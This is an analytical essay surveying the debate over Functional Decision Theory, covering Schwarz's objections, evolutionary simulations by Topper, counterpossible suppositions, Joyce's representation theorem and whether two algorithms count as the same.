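Schwarz would build a CDT agent that cares about others. He accepts that problems resembling Blackmail and the Twin case probably came up often in human evolution, which might seem to favour people who refuse and cooperate. But evolution could have produced such people by changing what they want. If Donald is so proud that he would rather take Stormy down with him than submit, CDT recommends refusing, and blackmailers have a reason to leave him alone. If Twinky minds her clone's years in prison as much as her own, she adds the two sentences together. If the clone stays silent, the total is 2 years if Twinky does too and 10 if she confesses. If the clone confesses, the total is 10 either way. Silence is never worse and sometimes better, so a CDT agent with these concerns can choose it. Schwarz recommends Brian Skyrms's *Evolution of the Social Contract* and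 a chapter of Simon Blackburn's *Ruling Passions* for the evolutionary story.

Heighn objects that this changes the problem instead of solving it. The chess computer Deep Blue, he says, didn't beat Kasparov by defining the opening position as a win. He also complains that Schwarz needs a different adjustment for each case, and asks whether you would trust a theory like that in an artificial superintelligence. The chess comparison would be fair if Schwarz were trying to get a selfish Twinky to stay silent, but Schwarz thinks a selfish Twinky should confess. He is describing how to design an agent that does well in a world like ours. He allows that purely selfish agents might do better over their lifetimes if they followed FDT, but this doesn't persuade him that FDT's recommendations are right.

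James, who had challenged Schwarz about Blackmail, argues in the same comment that decision problems should work like unit tests, the small checks that programmers run on their software. You write the theory as a program that takes a problem and returns a strategy, and the problem as a program that scores the strategy. The theory passes if its strategy gets the highest score. James claims that only FDT passes every test. He doesn't mind if the tests are contrived, because he expects a theory that alone passes all of them to do better in ordinary situations too. He thinks that adjusting the utility function confuses goals with strategies and means giving up on a provably correct artificial general intelligence.

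Schwarz answered that someone still has to decide what counts as passing, and that he thinks FDT fails every test in his post. In Blackmail, for example, refusing can score highest if you start counting before the blackmailer makes her forecast, but paying scores highest if you start when the demand arrives. A programmer would have to choose a starting point, and writing the code wouldn't help with that choice.

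### An evolutionary simulation

Topper (2020) tried to settle the matter in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* with computer simulations in which agents who earn more leave more copies of themselves. In one, 10,000 agents meet in random pairs to play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets 10 and her partner gets 1. At the start, a third of the agents always cooperate, a third follow FDT, and a third always defect, which Topper treats as equivalent to following CDT. Each agent receives a signal about her partner's type that is right 90% of the time. FDT agents cooperate only if the signal indicates another FDT agent. In the first generation they can expect 6.8 points per game, compared with 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for cooperators.

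FDT came to dominate in this game if the signal was accurate enough. When it was right 60% of the time or less, FDT agents always defected and spread no faster than CDT agents, but they began to win at about 65%. They also took over from a large CDT majority, though only if the simulation included random mutations. FDT quickly took over in three of six runs of the transparent-box problem with random payoffs and predictor accuracy. FDT agents also won a number-guessing contest that Topper ran, but he built the CDT agents to ignore one another and admits that this was perhaps rather shallow.

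The simulations support the claim that selfish FDT agents do well on average when others can partly read them. Schwarz had already accepted that this often happens. He objected to using average success among selfish agents as the test, and more simulations of the same kind can't answer that objection. Topper also leaves out the sort of agent Schwarz would build, such as a CDT agent who values her partner's points as much as her own whenever the signal indicates that her partner is of her own kind. Cooperating then raises the joint total from 11 to 14 if her partner cooperates, and from 8 to 11 if her partner defects. She would make the same choices as Topper's FDT agents in the main example, and a population of agents like her should spread just as well.

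### Being better off and being rational

Besides charging that FDT is too incomplete to score, Bentham's Bulldog gives three arguments against the claim that it gets you the most utility. He points out that academic philosophers will think you silly for believing FDT, and that a government could torture everyone who believes it. He also imagines a predictor who gives a million dollars to people who would two-box in Newcomb's Problem. Yudkowsky and Soares had already granted that you can build cases like the first two against any theory. The third is essentially Newcomb's Revenge, so the same replies apply.

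He also argues that EDT agents do better when a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, because they are less likely to smoke and so are healthier on average. This is a mistake unless the lesion also affects which theory people follow. If the lesion is equally common among followers of every theory, they all get cancer equally often, and EDT agents also miss the pleasure of smoking. Non-smokers may well be healthier than smokers in the population at large, but that doesn't show that EDT agents are healthier than followers of other theories.

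The remaining argument from Bentham's Bulldog is harder to answer. Like Schwarz in his discussion of binding, he distinguishes dispositions that are good to have from choices that are rational. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* says that nobody disputes that one-boxers are better off on average, but that decision theory is about what is rational. (Schwarz does dispute that one-boxers are better off on average, because of Newcomb's Revenge.) Bentham's Bulldog adds that how to program an AI is an interesting but separate question.

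Yudkowsky and Soares's best reply in the paper is that a correct theory should endorse its own use. Given the chance, a CDT agent would change herself to stop following CDT in future problems but keep following it in any that had already begun. Yudkowsky and Soares think this makes CDT a weak candidate for the theory of rational choice. But they acknowledge that some causal decision theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept the inconsistency and consider it rational. On that view, you could have good reason to turn yourself into an FDT agent even if FDT is false.

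## Judging the theory by whether it is well defined

Before anyone can score FDT's advice, the theory has to give some. Yudkowsky and Soares write CDT and FDT as equations to show exactly what each recommends. In both, *P* is the agent's probabilities, *G* is a graph of what depends on what, *x* is what she has observed, and E(*V*) is the utility she can expect:

- CDT: choose the *a* that maximises E(*V* | do(Act = *a*), Obs = *x*)
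- FDT: choose the *a* that maximises E(*V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*))

Pearl's "do" operator sets a variable to some value, recalculates everything downstream of it in the graph, and leaves the rest alone. In Newcomb's Problem, a CDT agent sets the variable for her physical act. The prediction isn't downstream of her act, so the probability of a full box is the same either way and two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead. An FDT agent sets the variable for the output of her decision function. Her act and the prediction are both downstream of that output, so the probability of a full box is 0.99 if she sets it to one-boxing and 0.01 if she sets it to two-boxing.

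The FDT equation also lacks the term Obs = *x*. An FDT agent uses an observation only to pick which output to vary, such as its output for a full box or for an empty one. When Yudkowsky and Soares apply the equation to the transparent boxes, they put the term Obs = full back in. If the FDT agent conditioned on that term, it would take both boxes, as a CDT agent does. They don't use the term in their calculation, so they presumably included it by mistake.

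### What the agent supposes

In the FDT equation, the agent supposes that FDT outputs a certain act. But earlier in the same section, Yudkowsky and Soares define expected utility for all three theories by what happens if "the action *a* is executed". Schwarz complained about this switch as a referee.

If the agent in FDT is meant to suppose that she performs the act, Schwarz says, then FDT is a special case of CDT. CDT as formulated by Robert Stalnaker, Allan Gibbard, William Harper and Joyce already evaluates an act by what would be the case if the agent performed it. Schwarz would then want an argument for some surprising claims about English. If you can see that the box is full, the natural answer to "What would you get if you took both boxes?" is $1,001,000, but an FDT agent who imagines two-boxing imagines that the box is probably empty. Schwarz allows that "if" can sometimes be read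 this way when the predictor is very reliable, as Terry Horgan has pointed out. But the ordinary reading is still available, and facts about which agents get rich can't determine what a sentence means.

Blackmail shows that the two suppositions differ. In the paper's version, the blackmailer demands $1,000, exposure would cost $1,000,000, and she wrongly expects payment 0.09% of the time. If FDT outputs "refuse", the agent loses $900 on average, which is better than paying. But 99.91% of the time no demand arrives, so there is nothing for her to refuse. Supposing that she refuses would exclude all those cases, since it is trivially true that if she refused, she would refuse. (Yudkowsky and Soares add that she would pay if the error rate were 0.011%. They must mean 0.11%, because at 0.011% refusing would cost only $110.)

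Schwarz recommends saying that the agent evaluates act A in problem P by supposing that FDT outputs A in P. The FDT equation already works this way, so the change would mainly affect the prose and the general definition of expected utility.

### Supposing the impossible

A mathematical function can't give a different output for the same input, any more than 6288 + 1048 can equal something other than 7336. An FDT agent therefore has to suppose something that could not be true, which philosophers call a counterpossible. Schwarz knows of no good model for doing this.

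Mathematicians do seem to suppose impossible things when they prove a claim by contradiction. For example, they suppose that there is a largest prime and derive a larger one. Schwarz points out that they accept "if A were the case, B would be the case" whenever B follows from A, however absurd B is. But everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If FDT actually recommends one-boxing, then "FDT recommends two-boxing" is such a falsehood. On this approach, if it were true, the second box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars, so we could not calculate an expected utility.

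MacAskill makes a related point in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. When he imagines the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336, either mathematics is radically different or every proposition is true. Since the laws of nature rest on mathematics, he imagines a world without atoms or anything of value, and this doesn't help him choose between boxes.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about claims like "the twin prime conjecture is false", even though either that claim or its negation is probably a contradiction. But the conjecture was open when they wrote, so for all mathematicians knew, it might have been false. An FDT agent has to suppose that her procedure recommends two-boxing when she is almost certain that it doesn't. Their other example, that elliptic curves should have different properties if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, is closer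 to the agent's situation because the theorem is known to be true. But it is a judgement about a single case and gives no rule for assigning probabilities.

Schwarz also argues that the agent's revised probabilities would be incoherent. When the agent supposes that FDT outputs two-boxing, she presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic, since she couldn't calculate anything otherwise. But some facts of elementary arithmetic entail that FDT doesn't output two-boxing. She would be certain of the premises and reject what follows from them, which violates classical probability theory.

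This difficulty starts before she supposes anything. Yudkowsky and Soares want her to put "most of" her probability on 6288 + 1048 being 7336, whereas a classically coherent agent is certain of every logical truth. Real agents can't meet that standard. *Embedded Agency* (2019) argues that any computable beliefs about logic must leave something out, because the consequences of a belief keep growing. It describes logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues proposed in 2016, as an early attempt to build mathematical uncertainty into a theory of learning. So incoherence alone needn't refute FDT. But a theory of what to believe before working something out doesn't settle what to suppose afterwards.

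Schwarz has another worry, which would remain even if the supposition were possible. We understand fairly well how to suppose that a particular event at a particular time had gone differently, but we have no good model for supposing a general proposition such as "FDT outputs A for this problem", which has no time or place.

In 2020, a reader signing as D gave an everyday example, which Schwarz restated. Alice pays Fred $20 on Monday for walking her dog, and on Friday she asks for $9 back. She convinces him that she paid in full only because she had worked out that FDT would recommend returning the $9. Otherwise she would have paid him $10. If FDT outputs "return it", Fred ends up with $11, and if it outputs "keep it", he ends up with $10. So FDT recommends returning the money, although he already has the $20. D asked whether Fred should hallucinate a different sum in his pocket while he works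 this out. Under the FDT equation, he should leave the $20 out of the calculation, except to identify which output he is varying. But he still needs a graph connecting that output to what Alice paid him.

Finally, Schwarz asks whether you can suppose that FDT gives a different answer to one problem while holding its answers to all other problems fixed. If not, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because a different act has advantages in a different problem.

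Yudkowsky and Soares seem to answer this in two ways. In the transparent boxes problem, the outputs for a full box and an empty box are separate variables, and changing one doesn't change the other. But their conclusion describes an FDT agent who hates the gym and would value being fit at $1,000,000. She goes today because next week's decision will be similar, and she expects that if she skips this session she will skip that one too. The two weeks are different inputs, since she knows the date, yet changing one output changes the other. Both treatments are sensible, but the paper has no rule for deciding when two problems are similar enough for their outputs to change together. In their preferred version of FDT, the agent chooses a policy, with an act for every possible observation. That helps within one problem but doesn't determine how different problems are connected.

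### Joyce's theorem

A representation theorem shows that anyone whose preferences obey certain rules acts as if they were maximising expected utility. Such a theorem can support a decision theory without relying on intuitions about cases. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the theorem in Joyce's *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999) applies to FDT. Joyce holds that causal and evidential theorists agree about how to value prospects and disagree only about the "epistemic perspective" from which to evaluate acts. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that FDT adds another perspective.

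Schwarz doubts that Joyce's theorem applies to FDT. The theorem assumes that an agent's probabilities stay coherent when she supposes something, and counterpossible suppositions arguably make them incoherent. Blackmail causes a second conflict, because on the supposition that FDT recommends an act, the agent probably doesn't perform it. With the paper's numbers, on the supposition that FDT outputs "refuse", there is only a 0.09% chance that she actually refuses a demand. Schwarz says these two features contradict the first two points in Joyce's statement of the theorem.

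Schwarz's own reformulation might remove the second conflict. If the supposed proposition is "FDT outputs 'refuse'", then it is certain on its own supposition. But the coherence problem would remain. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on Joyce's general remarks about the scope of his theorem and don't check its conditions. Schwarz considers a representation theorem optional, so FDT could do without one, but Yudkowsky and Soares haven't shown that it has one.

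### Taking the graph as given

Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty with counterpossibles "technical rather than philosophical". They first write FDT with an operator called "true", which would update the agent's probabilities to fit any logical sentence, but they say it isn't clear how to define this operator. They instead supply the agent with a graph in advance, like the causal graph a CDT agent needs, except that it also shows how mathematical facts affect other things.

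Reasoning with a graph avoids the absurd conclusions, because the agent follows the graph's arrows instead of deriving everything that follows from a falsehood. But Schwarz's worries then apply to the question of which arrows belong in the graph. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a formal method for working that out, while Pearl has one for causes. They aren't sure that it can be done satisfactorily in Pearl's framework, and call it "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT.

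Calling the difficulty technical is hard to square with what Soares and Fallenstein wrote two years earlier in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015). They asked which laws of logic fail if a deterministic algorithm outputs something other than what it does output, and how this affects other algorithms, but said it was "not clear that these questions are meaningful". If the questions aren't meaningful, no technical advance will answer them.

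MacAskill concludes that FDT is less a new decision theory than a "promissory note". Demski replied in the comments that FDT was meant as an umbrella term for several theories and partly vague by design. He thinks updateless decision theory (UDT) is a clearer illustration. It chooses the policy with the highest expected value according to the agent's probabilities before she observes anything. Demski says UDT is well defined for single-player games, but acknowledges that this leaves out multiplayer games and logical uncertainty. UDT may therefore support some of the reasoning about earlier odds without providing the general account of subjunctive dependence that Schwarz asked for.

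### Supposing that you are a different kind of agent

Schwarz asks why the agent has to suppose anything impossible. She could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem", which could be true, since some possible agents do choose A. Those agents may not follow FDT, but he doesn't see why that matters.

The paper rejects a similar idea, a variant called FDT′. An FDT′ agent works out how well she would do if she used each of a set of alternative decision functions, then imitates the best. Yudkowsky and Soares object that in Newcomb's Problem the predictor predicts her actual function. To keep the prediction in line with her choice, she would have to imagine that predictors of her actual function treat it as if it behaved like the alternative. That brings back the impossible supposition.

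This doesn't answer Schwarz. If you had been a one-boxer all along, a good predictor who examined you would have modelled the function you had then, not the one you have now, and so would have predicted one-boxing. Nothing impossible has to happen, but you do have to suppose that you were already a one-boxer before she made her prediction.

His proposal would change the theory, however. Yudkowsky and Soares want two calculators on opposite sides of the universe to count as connected even if they have no common history. But if you had been a different kind of agent, an unrelated stranger who happens to reason exactly as you do would still be the same, so under his proposal you would have no reason to cooperate with her in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The case of a clone is less clear, because whatever made you different might have made her different too. The proposal would also avoid the result in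 Procreation, since your father's choice doesn't depend on what kind of person you are. If you want FDT's verdict about the stranger, you therefore have a reason to prefer its odder supposition, but the argument against FDT′ doesn't provide that reason.

### What the paper says about EDT and CDT

Schwarz accuses the paper of misdescribing rival theories, for example by claiming that EDT tells an agent to perform any act she is certain she will perform. He guesses that this claim rests on two assumptions, that the value of an act with probability zero is undefined and that any number is greater than undefined. He says that many people, from Kolmogorov to Alan Hájek, have argued against the first, and he can't see why anyone would believe the second.

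Yudkowsky and Soares do make the claim repeatedly. But in the public version they stipulate, just after their equation for EDT, that the agent doesn't consider acts with probability zero, so they aren't comparing a number with something undefined. The stipulation makes the claim true of the EDT they define, though a defender of EDT needn't accept it. Their case against EDT doesn't depend on the stipulation, because they also use problems such as XOR Blackmail, in which the agent isn't certain what she will do.

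Schwarz also says Yudkowsky and Soares ignore arguments by Ahmed and Huw Price that cases like the smoking lesion would have to be highly unusual. The public version of their paper concedes much of this, calling the smoking lesion problem "badly confused" and recommending that philosophers abandon it.

His other main example is the claim that CDT, too, requires agents to imagine impossibilities. He quotes the paper's statement that causal decision theorists ask us to imagine the agent's act changing "while holding fixed the behavior of the agent's decision function", and asks, "Who says that?" When he imagines someone one-boxing, he imagines that her decision function outputs one-boxing. He says that David Lewis, Joyce and Skyrms all have versions of CDT that don't need impossible propositions, and that Pearl's plausibly doesn't either.

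The sentence is in the public version, where it describes someone who imagines the act changing but keeps the prediction fixed. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, this is not impossible, because the predictor could be wrong. The paper has a better case with its graph for CDT. Applying "do" to the act cuts its link to the agent's predisposition, so the agent one-boxes while still predisposed to two-box. That is odd, but a freak event in her brain could cause it. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that in a deterministic world, only one act is truly possible. But the past and the laws of nature rule out the other acts, and these could have been different, unlike the output of a mathematical function. Schwarz is therefore mostly right about this.

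### Whether two algorithms match

Even if you knew how to suppose that your algorithm gives a different output, you would still need to know who else is running it. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two calculators run the same algorithm if the foreign minus sign means "positive", and different algorithms if it means what ours does. He thinks no further fact settles the matter, so whether a predictor is running your algorithm depends on an arbitrary interpretation of her symbols. Most accounts of computation also allow one physical process to run many algorithms at once. If part of the US economy happened to match the structure of FDT's algorithm, supposing that the algorithm gave a different output would mean supposing that the economy was different too.

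Bentham's Bulldog took this further in 2026. A predictor will hardly ever run exactly your algorithm. Your algorithm couldn't have given a different output, and he thinks there is no fact of the matter about whether, if it had, the predictor's slightly different one would have too. His examples include two brothers and two versions of Anthropic's model Claude.

Schwarz considers asking instead what you would expect if you *learned* that your algorithm outputs a certain act. This question has an answer, but using it turns FDT into a version of EDT. Learning that your algorithm outputs smoking would be evidence that you have the lesion, so FDT would advise you not to smoke, which is the advice it is supposed to avoid.

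Schwarz also compares two predictors who always make the same predictions. One checks for a gene that correlates 99.9% with two-boxing, and the other simulates you, making mistakes only when your choice doesn't match your gene. He says that FDT recommends two-boxing with the first and one-boxing with the second, and that it shouldn't matter which predictor you face. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of his post replies that FDT recommends two-boxing in both cases, because the simulation's output always matches the gene and so FDT's recommendation can't affect it. This may be the better analysis, but neither Schwarz nor the commenter can point to a rule in the paper that settles the disagreement.

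Bentham's Bulldog concludes that FDT gives no verdict in any situation. This goes beyond his argument, because his point about Newcomb's Problem covers only predictors who don't simulate you exactly. Levinstein and Soares define subjunctive dependence for cases where several things implement the same function, and an exact simulation is such a case.

Other replies in the same discussion say that CDT has similar trouble. One commenter grants that it is unclear how to construct a graph of logical dependence, but says almost the same of causal graphs, because Pearl's definitions are ultimately fairly circular. Another asks whether any fact determines which possible world is closest to ours, as Lewis's version of CDT requires. Schwarz said in 2022 that CDT and EDT have fully precise formulations while FDT is "still only a sketch", but Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision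 theory*, says that decision theory still lacks a unified modelling language and often leaves key concepts implicit.

The comparison only partly helps FDT. An experimenter can often test an arrow in a causal graph by changing one thing and seeing whether another changes, but nobody can make a function give a different output for the same input. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that their equation for FDT rests on "shakier philosophical foundations" than the one for CDT.

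A more constructive reply in the discussion shows that some dependencies can be proved. In its example, you are in a red room, playing a Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin in a blue room. You both run FDT, but your twin's version is written in a programming language that swaps upper-case and lower-case letters. Suppose FDT cooperates in your situation. Swapping "red" and "blue" throughout that computation gives another valid computation, so FDT also cooperates for someone in the blue room. Translating the program into the other language provably makes no difference, so your twin cooperates. By the same argument, if FDT defects in your situation, your twin defects. You therefore compare mutual cooperation with mutual defection, and cooperate.

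This is a good answer for exact copies. It also works for the two calculators, since differences in notation don't matter if you can work out one output from the other. It partly answers Schwarz's question about other problems, because it proves that FDT's outputs in the red room and the blue room are linked. But it doesn't help with a predictor who reasons only somewhat like you.

It also works only while you don't know what you will do, as the commenter acknowledges. If you could already prove that FDT cooperates, assuming that it defects would let you derive anything, including that your twin cooperates. Demski mentions a similar difficulty for EDT in his comment on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, saying there are big problems applying it to computer programs that can prove too much about their own actions.
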